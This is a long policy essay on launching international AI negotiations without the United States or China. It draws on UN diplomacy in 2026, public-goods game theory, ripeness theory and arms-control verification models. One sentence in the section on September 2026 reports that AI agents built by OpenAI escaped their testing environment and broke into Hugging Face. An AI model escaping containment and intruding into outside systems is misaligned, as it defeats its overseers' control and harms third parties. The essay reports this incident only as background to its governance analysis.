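# Starting International AI Negotiations Without Commitments from Key States

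## What it means to open talks before the major powers agree

In international negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to agree on common rules for developing and using the technology. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States and China lead in building those models, so a treaty without either of them may not work as intended. A key state is one whose participation an agreement needs to reach its stated goal. A key state becomes a holdout when it refuses to join the talks, accept binding terms, or ratify what the others have agreed.

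Some governments want to start writing rules now and bring in a major holdout later, while others think that talks without the leading powers waste effort or do harm. The two camps often misunderstand each other because "starting negotiations" can mean anything from ministers giving speeches at a summit to delegates arguing over the wording of a treaty article.

### From dialogue to entry into force

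The loosest form of talks is dialogue, meaning official meetings with no mandate to produce an agreed text. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. At the launch, China's deputy foreign minister praised both as platforms for communication, consensus building and cooperation (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Attending such a forum commits a state to very little, since it doesn't have to draft anything or come back.

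A negotiating mandate is a formal decision to negotiate toward an agreed text, often by a deadline. It usually settles who may take part, what the text will cover and how delegates will make decisions. The decision rule matters a great deal to a reluctant state, which could block decisions under consensus but be outvoted under majority voting.

Four more stages follow the mandate, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, shows how far apart they can be. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that works by consensus, began negotiating the treaty in January 1994. By August 1996 it had a text that nearly all the delegates could accept, but India blocked it. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but adoption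 did not make it binding on any state.

The United States and China both signed two weeks later, on 24 September, the first day they could. Signing a treaty of this kind indicates that a government intends to join. It also creates a limited duty under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for making treaties. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the new treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

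Ratification is the domestic act by which a state that has signed a treaty takes on its full obligations. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. In October 1999, the Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. China has not ratified it either.

A treaty usually enters into force, meaning it begins to bind its parties, once a set number of states have ratified it. The test ban treaty goes further and requires ratification by 44 named states. A clause that delays obligations until enough states, or particular states, have joined is called a participation threshold. The test ban's threshold has never been met, so the treaty still does not fully bind Britain and France, which ratified it in 1998.

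Little of the dispute over AI negotiations concerns dialogues, which the United States and China both attend and which can be held without promises from either. The dispute begins when states consider a mandate to negotiate. Advocates of waiting want the key states to commit beforehand either to negotiate towards binding terms or to accept them. These commitments differ greatly, because a government that agrees to negotiate in good faith can still reject the result. Hardly any government will promise to accept a text that nobody has written yet, so requiring acceptance would rule out almost every negotiation, including those among willing states. It is more reasonable to require only a commitment to negotiate, but whether to start is a hard question when a key state refuses even that.

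### Four ways to refuse

Holdouts do not all behave alike, and the differences affect what the remaining states can expect to achieve.

A state may stay away altogether. All nine nuclear-armed states did so in 2017, when a UN conference drafted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Their absence left the other delegates free to write the strict ban they wanted, and none of the nine has joined the treaty since.

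A state may also attend the talks but reject binding terms. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went to India in February 2026 to promote American AI exports. He said there that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, Telegraph India reported in *We reject global AI governance*. A state that attends with this position hears what the others plan and can argue for a weaker text. If the talks run by consensus, it can insist on one.

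Some states sign a treaty and then do not ratify it. The United States has done this with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which it signed in 1970. Often a president agrees to something that the legislature will not pass, so foreign negotiators may deal with a sincere counterpart and still end up with a holdout. It is also hard to say when a state has refused, because a government that delays for ten years may call itself undecided throughout.

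The harshest course is to obstruct others, and the standard example is US policy toward the International Criminal Court. The United States voted against the court's founding statute in 1998, signed it at the end of 2000, and told the UN in 2002 that it would not become a party. It then pressed other governments to promise never to surrender Americans to the court, and Congress restricted military aid to many of the court's members that refused. The US response changed several times in about four years, under two presidents, so a forecast based on its first reaction would have been wrong at least once.

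The Trump administration came close to obstruction when it temporarily blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, early access to their systems. It lifted the block in October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Nobody was negotiating a treaty over that access, and the administration's motive may have had nothing to do with international rules. Still, a state that is home to the leading laboratories can keep foreign inspectors away from the systems they want to inspect, which a state could never do merely by declining to sign a convention.

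### September 2026

Governments had discussed AI for some years before it became a major topic at the UN's annual gathering of leaders. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Part of the reason was an incident that July, when AI agents built by the American company OpenAI got out of their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

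On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement. Leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries signed it with them, from Germany, Canada and Australia to Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and so did the president of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands, each with its own addressee:

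1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
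3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is more ambitious than the Call itself, in which the signatories asked member states only to explore the idea and did not request a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the Call creates no agency or testing regime and leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate. In treaty-making, the Call belongs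 to the stage before a mandate, as an attempt to gather support for one.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the launch list, though others could still endorse the statement. Absence from the list is weak evidence of what a government will refuse. Two days after the launch, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states from the chair to write rules together within the UN. At the same meeting, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports both speeches.

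The United States is much clearer about what it refuses. The Council had met on AI in 2023 and 2024, but this meeting was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international safeguards. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, answered that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers technology in the US government. (President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that "superintelligence" was a better name for AI, so the word covers the whole technology here.) Kratsios wanted sovereign nations to regulate for their own people. He said international bodies should share best practices that help countries build domestic capacity, because "you cannot govern technology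 you do not understand", as quoted in The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Kratsios said that the United States supports dialogue on emerging technologies, but that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance," as quoted by dpa-AFX. In the terms set out above, his government accepts the dialogue stage and refuses the mandate. The word "allowed" goes a little further, because a state that only wanted to stay outside an agreement would have no need to stop others from drifting into one. Kratsios did not say in the speech whether the United States would act to prevent them.

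Despite the refusal, the American government is taking some steps at home. Kratsios told the Council that the government works with the leading laboratories on testing new models. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside assessment. The accord is voluntary, but it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to *AISN #83* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

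China's position is harder to classify. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to support the UN as the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries, and hoped a global framework based on broad consensus would form early. The fullest account is in Chinese, in the state news agency Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and wanted humans to keep the final decision in military uses. Much of the speech was about every country's right to choose its own AI technology. He attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, in apparent reference to the United States. He again argued for the UN as the main channel at the Council on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

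This answer is on its face friendlier than the American one, and it partly overlaps with the third demand of the Call, but China did not sign the Call. In Xinhua's account, Fu named no limits that Chinese developers would have to observe and no inspections that China would allow. His preference for broad consensus may reflect a wish for rules that everyone will follow, or it may be a way to block rules that China dislikes. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), also from Xinhua, reports that Russia's deputy ambassador was blunter, saying that states should decide on controls nationally and that the dialogue must be intergovernmental and rest on consensus. Unlike the United States, China has not refused a mandate. It has not committed to accepting binding terms either, and it does not have to choose until somebody proposes some.

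Meanwhile, the United States and China are talking to each other directly. On 20 September, a day before the Call, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House the day after Kratsios spoke, and a narrow arrangement on AI incidents came out of that week. In bilateral talks, neither side can outvote the other, the agenda can stay short, and either can leave without having to answer to a hundred smaller states. An American official who rejects a UN institution has therefore not taken a position on a notification channel with China.

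Governments that favour rules also object to particular proposals. The European Commission's president signed the Call in September, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that in November the European Union joined the United States in objecting to a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance. A General Assembly committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. China has backed a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. A state that opposes a proposal in one forum may well accept a similar one in another.

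The governments behind the Call, and others that think like them, therefore face three questions. Should they seek a negotiating mandate while the United States rejects one and China has promised nothing? If they do, what can go wrong, from an agenda that suits the wrong people to a treaty that nobody enforces? How might they design the talks and the text to limit the damage?

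## Which states an AI agreement cannot do without

Before the governments behind the Call decide whether to start without the United States or China, they need to know what they would lose without each country. A common view is that no agreement on AI is worth negotiating unless both take part. The title of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) expresses most of this view. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article, argues that China must take part. It points out that China is the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability. Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Rules that bind only Western developers would not cover these models.

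But the same author wants middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, to build an arrangement that the United States and China can join later. So one can believe that a regime must eventually include China and still think other states should start without it.

Proposals for a complete halt give a firmer reason for needing both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until they have dealt with the catastrophic risks. It treats the two countries as essential because most frontier development happens there, and it expects a coalition they lead to be able to bring in other developers or suppress their work. Governments also want AI agreements for other purposes. *International Institutions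 for Advanced AI* (2023), which discusses a general governance body, is more guarded. It argues that the body's effectiveness would depend on its membership and on how it sets standards, and that its rules may need to cover the countries with frontier firms in particular. The harm from a state's absence depends on how each state's effort affects progress toward the agreement's goal.

### How efforts add up

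A global public good is a benefit that reaches every country, whether or not that country helped pay for it, and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it is useful to think of AI safety this way, and compares it with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

Such goods differ in how many countries must help to provide them. The economist Scott Barrett sorted them this way in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, and a review of the same title (Anomaly 2009) presents the result as a spectrum. Single best efforts are at one end. One capable country can supply these for everybody, as with a missile system that could divert an asteroid. Weakest-link goods are at the other end and need every country. Polio eradication is an example, because it requires every country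 to eliminate the disease. Aggregate efforts fall in between and depend on countries' combined contributions. Slowing climate change is one of these, and Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that their absence would hardly matter.

Some goals depend on a threshold, a case Barrett has studied with Astrid Dannenberg. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* uses global warming as an example. Suppose catastrophe follows only if the planet warms by more than 2°C, and the large emitters must act to prevent it. A large emitter that is confident that enough others will act has a selfish reason to act too, because its own effort then averts the catastrophe. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and in experiments people usually cooperate, especially if they can talk to and watch one another.

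Cooperation becomes much harder when nobody knows where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg show that the situation reverts to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by contributing less, whatever the others do. This matters for AI because nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of a system. Negotiators can set a threshold in a treaty, but states that doubt it marks the real danger have less reason to stay below it.

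### Ten units of risk reduction

Suppose that two leading states could each reduce some risk by 4 units and eight other states could each reduce it by 0.25, for a total of ten units. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the types of goal.

| Type of goal | Eight others alone | Eight others and one leader | Two leaders alone | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
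| Weakest participant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Threshold at 5 units | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold at 7 units | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the result depends on the states' total effort, the eight achieve a fifth of the goal alone and three fifths with one leader. With a weakest-link goal, everyone gets only the share of the task that the least cooperative state completes, so a single refusal brings the result to zero. If there is a threshold, the states receive all ten units once their combined effort reaches it, and none before that.

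The threshold rows differ in which states are key. At 5 units, the eight small states need one leader, but it can be either the United States or China, so neither could block the agreement alone. A single leader supplies only 4 units and needs at least four small states to reach 5. At 7 units, both leaders are key states, because without either one the rest reach only 6. The two leaders together can reach 7 without the small states. Two governments that agree AI risk has a threshold but place it slightly differently could therefore disagree completely about whether to start.

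The zero for two leaders acting alone on a weakest-link goal assumes that the other eight states can also do the dangerous thing. If only the leaders can, they achieve the whole goal by themselves. According to *The Corona-Pandemic*, which applies game theory to disease control, the outcome of a weakest-link game cannot rise above the lowest level that any player would choose alone. Extra effort by the more willing states is then wasted, and they do better to help or persuade the reluctant one.

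All these figures also assume that a holdout carries on as before while the others restrain themselves, but it may speed up instead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling study of a pause between two leading AI powers, examines rules that the leader might adopt while the follower keeps racing, including a monthly ceiling on risk. In its calibration, these rules lower the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall probability of one. The calibration may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, an agreement with one leader could be worse than none, and the 6 in the table would be negative.

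### Four things governments might want

The claim that both leaders are indispensable is most convincing for a halt to dangerous training. If one system, trained anywhere, could cause the catastrophe, the halt is a weakest-link goal, and a treaty with only one leader protects nobody from the other. Only states that can train such a system count as links, so states like Monaco need not join. The conclusion changes if the danger instead grows with the number of reckless projects, because stopping half of them would then be worth something, and the goal would be more like a sum. People who argue about whether a partial halt is pointless often disagree, without noticing, about which of these cases applies.

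The number of states an agreement needs may also grow over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps increasing during a pause that both sides obey, so a secret project would catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year. The study is about the two leading countries, but the same growth would presumably bring other countries within reach of that frontier. A pause that needs two states when it begins might, for example, need six after five years.

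Incident reporting comes closest to a simple sum of states' contributions, since each report adds to what everyone knows. The Indian Express argues that India should seek a place in any reporting scheme because harms that originate elsewhere will reach Indian markets. A state can report such harm without the consent of the country that built the system. But it can't report a near miss inside an American or Chinese laboratory, and governments may have the most to learn from those incidents. A scheme without the leading AI states would be useful, but its members would learn of many problems late.

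Testing standards require writing a good test and getting countries to adopt it. Writing the test is close to a single best effort, because one competent institute can do it and every other country can use the result. Adoption is a coordination problem, which Barrett covers in a separate chapter. Companies that sell in many countries would rather pass one test than ten, so each country that adopts the common test makes it more attractive to the next. Past some point, even reluctant governments may find it easier to use the common test than to maintain their own. Neither leader is strictly necessary for writing the test or getting it adopted. Testing an unreleased model, however, requires the cooperation of the state that hosts the laboratory, which can deny access, as the United States briefly did to Britain's AI Security Institute.

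Market-access rules hardly fit the scheme. A government that lets companies sell AI systems only on certain conditions can shut out those that refuse, so the benefit is not a public good in the economists' sense. The strength of these rules depends on how many customers the participating states have, and eight states with little AI research may have a great many. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), access to the European market has already changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. However, market-access rules do not reach a model that its developer uses only internally, and they can do little about an open-weight model that people download.

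### Why a state that would gain may still stay out

Even if a goal depends only on the sum of states' efforts and every state would be better off if they all acted, some may prefer to free ride, gaining from others' restraint without restraining themselves. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and found in two economic models that such treaties achieve little. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) has a simpler model in which all states are identical, and a stripped-down form of it needs only two quantities.

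Suppose that a state loses c by restraining itself, that its restraint gives a benefit b to every state, including itself, and that b is less than c. No state will then restrain itself alone. Now suppose k states sign a treaty and decide together what to do. If they all restrain themselves, each gains kb − c, so they will do it if kb is greater than c and otherwise do nothing. The stable treaty has the smallest number of members k for which kb exceeds c.

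In a group of ten states, each state that acts gives every state a benefit of b = 1 and itself loses c = 2.5. Two members would each end up with 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they would not act. Three members would each end up with 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they would. The stable size is therefore 3, and the seven states outside the agreement each receive 3 without acting.

If a fourth state joined, it would receive 4 and give up 2.5, leaving it with 1.5 instead of the 3 it had outside. It would leave again, because the other three would carry on without it. Each of those three stays because the treaty would collapse without it. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes a more gradual version in which members do more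 whenever a state joins and less whenever one leaves.

The treaty of three produces a total gain of 22.5, most of which goes to the outsiders. If all ten states restrained themselves, each would gain 7.5, or 75 in total. The size of a stable treaty depends on c. If c rises to 9.5, all ten states must take part before restraint pays, so a full treaty is stable, but each state gains only 0.5. If c falls to 1.5, two states are enough, and they produce 17 of a possible 85. Barrett finds that sovereign states can keep up full cooperation among many members only when the total gain, and so the need for cooperation, is small.

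For governments that hope to start early, the fourth state is the main worry, because in Barrett's model a working treaty makes staying out attractive. Advocates of starting often expect the opposite, that outsiders will join once a treaty works. The incentive to stay out exists even though Barrett assumes that every signatory keeps its word.

The model describes AI poorly in at least one respect, because its states are identical and it cannot predict which of them will join. Using the unequal states from the table gives a worse result. Suppose each unit of risk reduction is worth 1 to every state and costs 2.5 to the state that supplies it. Three small states can still form a stable treaty, in which each bears a cost of 0.625 and gains 0.75. A leader that joined them would add 4 units at a cost of 10, leaving it 6 worse off than if it had stayed out. Even with all ten states in the treaty,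 a leader would bear a cost of 10 and gain 10. On these numbers, the leaders join only if they fear the risk more than the others do or are offered something in return. They may well fear it more, since a laboratory accident would probably hurt the laboratory's own country first.

Barrett's model leaves out other things that can keep a treaty together. In his account, the threat of trade sanctions against outsiders deterred free riding on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He also observes that most treaties attract more members than their participation thresholds require, which suggests that many of these thresholds help states coordinate more than they deter free riders. The model therefore shows what to expect when a treaty offers nothing except the public good.

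### How far ahead the leaders are

Whether China can wreck a halt depends on how close its developers are to the frontier, and estimates of that gap vary widely. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford University puts private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. The gap is much narrower when measured by the number of notable models, as listed by the research group Epoch AI. For 2025, South Korea's science ministry counts 59 American models on the list, 35 Chinese ones and eight of its own country's. Brookings gives both sets of figures.

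Neither measures capability directly, since a country can spend badly or release many middling models. Still, Brookings describes the best Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier, and ABC News reports that they have made major advances and won users among American companies, even though US-led restrictions bar China from the most advanced AI chips. China therefore trails by much more in money and chips than in results. This may be partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, while Beijing accuses Washington of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a monopoly. If the American charge is even partly true, a halt in the United States would slow China somewhat too, and China would be less able to race ahead than the follower is in the models of a two-sided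 contest.

For a halt, China is a key state now, and it would remain one even if its laboratories were a year or so behind. The gap between China and the next country is wider. South Korea's eight models are impressive for its resources, but Brookings judges that they fall short of the best American and Chinese systems, and concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole range of chips, computing and models. The five largest American spenders expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.

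### The states that supply the chips

A state that trains no leading AI models can still decide whether others are able to. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography systems that print circuits onto silicon, along with optics, measuring equipment, wafers and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. The American technology industry depends on all of these, according to Brookings. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. In the example above, the Netherlands might count for 0.25 based on its own AI output, but it has some influence over how much the two leaders can add to their 4.

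These states would also matter to a deal between only the United States and China. Each would want assurance that the other had no secret project, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that checking compliance will probably take international cooperation, partly because the hardware supply chain is spread around the world. To trace the chips, inspectors would have to ask the countries that make them.

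This influence has limits. Under the foreign direct product rules, the US Commerce Department can control some chipmaking equipment that companies make abroad with American technology, so allied governments do not always have final control over their own exports. Allies also depend on the United States. Japan's Noetra initiative, which is developing models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. In June 2026 the US government directed the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Withholding chipmaking machines would take far longer to have an effect, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. China's progress under the chip restrictions suggests that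 even a determined attempt to cut off supplies only slows a country down.

The suppliers would also have to act together, and the United States has been organising them for its own purposes. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling recipients that they cannot both sign Pax Silica and belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings thinks that middle powers should not use their place in the supply chain to exert pressure, whereas Forethought, a research group, wants them to trade chips for guaranteed access to American AI. The suppliers also differ over international rules. Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's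 machines, signed the Call in September, but Japan was not among the signatories at launch.

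## Reasons to wait until the major powers are willing

The governments behind the Call could ask the UN General Assembly for a negotiating mandate without American consent, since no state has a veto there. How long people who advise against this would wait depends on their reasons. Those who think Washington and Beijing are not yet suffering enough from their rivalry would wait for a crisis, while those who think nobody could check compliance would wait for better technology. An older argument from nuclear strategy, taken literally, implies waiting indefinitely.

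### Until the rivalry hurts

Diplomats often say that a conflict is not yet ripe for settlement, and the American political scientist William Zartman (2000) developed this idea into a theory in *Ripeness*. He calls a conflict ripe when both sides believe that they are stuck in a painful stalemate, that they cannot escape it by escalating, and that a negotiated way out is possible. The pain can be unequal, and a recent or looming catastrophe often makes the parties feel it. Zartman holds that serious negotiation cannot begin until a conflict is ripe, and that it may still fail even then.

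By this test, talks between the United States and China on binding AI rules look unripe. The American government has a large lead in money and chips and little reason to think it is stuck. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly the kind of warning Zartman has in mind, but Kratsios still rejected global governance two months later.

The argument can guide a government only if somebody can recognise ripeness before the talks succeed. Zartman concedes that his theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come. He claims that observers can recognise one that has arrived from leaders' statements that they cannot go on and that the other side might deal, and from casualties and costs that support those statements. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook by Zartman and de Soto, applies this idea by showing mediators how to judge whether a stalemate exists and how the parties see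 it.

Such judgements have a mixed record. Alvaro de Soto, the handbook's other author, mediated for the UN in El Salvador. In November 1989 guerrillas there fought their way into the capital but could not bring down the government, and de Soto later described this as the moment when each side saw that it could not win. He published that account ten years afterwards, when he knew the outcome. In June 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade and reported that Yugoslavia's leaders felt too little urgency for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who negotiated the end of the Bosnian war in 1995, called this "a crucial misreading". If two such experienced American diplomats could disagree about the same visit, governments will surely disagree about whether Washington is ready for an AI treaty.

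Several critics have called the theory circular, arguing that analysts call a moment ripe when the talks worked. Zartman answers that ripeness has its own signs, which researchers can look for regardless of how the talks turned out. This partly meets the objection, but he also sets aside talks that the parties hold for show, and admits that sincere and insincere motives are hard to tell apart at the outset. When talks begin in an unripe conflict and fail, the theory's defenders can always class them as insincere, so it is difficult to say what would refute the theory. The Israelis and Palestinians negotiated repeatedly between 1991 and 2010 without reaching peace. A paper from the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology in Germany raises a related doubt about whether half a century of their conflict can really have contained no ripe moment.

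Zartman's theory does not imply that the willing states should wait. It is about adversaries, and Norway, Kenya and Singapore are not fighting each other over AI, so they can negotiate among themselves without contradicting it. Zartman also observes that when a conflict ripens, the parties seize on proposals that "usually have been in the air for a long time", so somebody has to write those proposals before then. A conflict can also ripen before a disaster happens. In South Africa, the government and its opponents negotiated from 1990 to 1994 because they feared a future catastrophe, when the violence had not yet reached its worst.

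Zartman himself notes that people can misuse the idea as an excuse for doing nothing. He also warns that pressure meant to ripen a conflict sometimes stiffens resistance. When the United States pressed Iran to release the American hostages in 1979 and 1980, Iran's leaders took the pressure as proof that they were right to hold out.

### Gray's paradox

The British-American strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* that states need arms control when they might go to war with each other, but the same hostility prevents them from agreeing on it. Once relations are good enough for an agreement, in his view, they no longer need one.

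A supporter of waiting can accept only part of this argument. If Gray is right, the United States and China will become willing to limit AI only when their rivalry has faded and a limit matters less. A treaty worth waiting for would then never come, and it would make more sense to give up on treaties between rivals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank that writes in Gray's tradition, comes close to this conclusion. It argues that once the United States has a treaty, it protects the process, hesitates to call out violations, and keeps observing the terms long after its opponents have stopped.

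The Cold War is the obvious test of Gray's argument. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal 2020) says that verified agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. The two countries were hostile when they made these agreements. They signed their first strategic arms limits in May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan. Gray's defenders can reply that rivals limit only the weapons they can do without. This is plausible for some of the agreements, but the INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles that both sides had recently built at great expense.

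Gray's paradox is too strong, then, but rivals do seldom agree to limit arms. A better explanation should account for both this pattern and its exceptions.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rivals spend a great deal on arms when they could negotiate the same outcome without the expense. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. But a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't do that.

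Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of completing a new weapon. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watcher notices it with probability τ. The deal ends if the watcher notices an attempt or if the finished weapon appears. The first state has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

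S is what the deal saves the two sides, all of which the watcher could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the next period. The left side is the reward the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 0.4, G is 3 and k is 0.1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watcher needs at least a 41% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the watcher needs at least an 82% chance. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how much more monitoring is needed as secret projects get faster. AI may be moving in that direction, since secret projects speed up as computing power becomes more plentiful.

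Sometimes a state can detect another's cheating well enough with satellites and spies, and the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the watched state has to open up, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also reveal where its defences are weak or whom to recruit for a coup. If it reveals too much, the watching state does better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the watching state is tempted to break it. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

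Gray blamed hostility for the failure of arms control, but the model contradicts this. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, there would always be some deal that both sides preferred to none, however strong the temptation to cheat. On this view, rivals fail to agree because inspections also reveal other information that could put the inspected state at risk.

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors were supposed to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq obstructed them, though it had suspended the programmes by 1996. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. His Special Security Office both concealed weapons work and guarded him personally, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. Almost all the visits that Iraq blocked involved that office or his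 palaces. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That claim is much harder to establish than his reason for blocking the inspectors.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but never armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would learn of any being built. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let France expand its forces quickly, so limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might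 then have stopped relying on British protection.

Twice during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on arms control, then succeeded after the monitoring changed. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites could count missile silos. The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles that satellites could miss. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In new talks from 1985, they proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership concluded that inspections would embarrass its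 generals more than they would weaken the country.

These comparisons are the most persuasive part of the study. The arms races it covers account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the spending better monitoring would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also chose their settings for variety and did not count every attempt at arms control, so other obstacles may matter as much elsewhere.

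The INF case offers evidence both for waiting and for starting early. A supporter of waiting can argue that the first round was premature. But in that round the negotiators learned which inspections neither side could accept, and in the second they arrived at the workable procedure. If both governments had waited for a safe method of inspection before talking, it isn't clear who would have designed one.

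### Whether anyone can check AI

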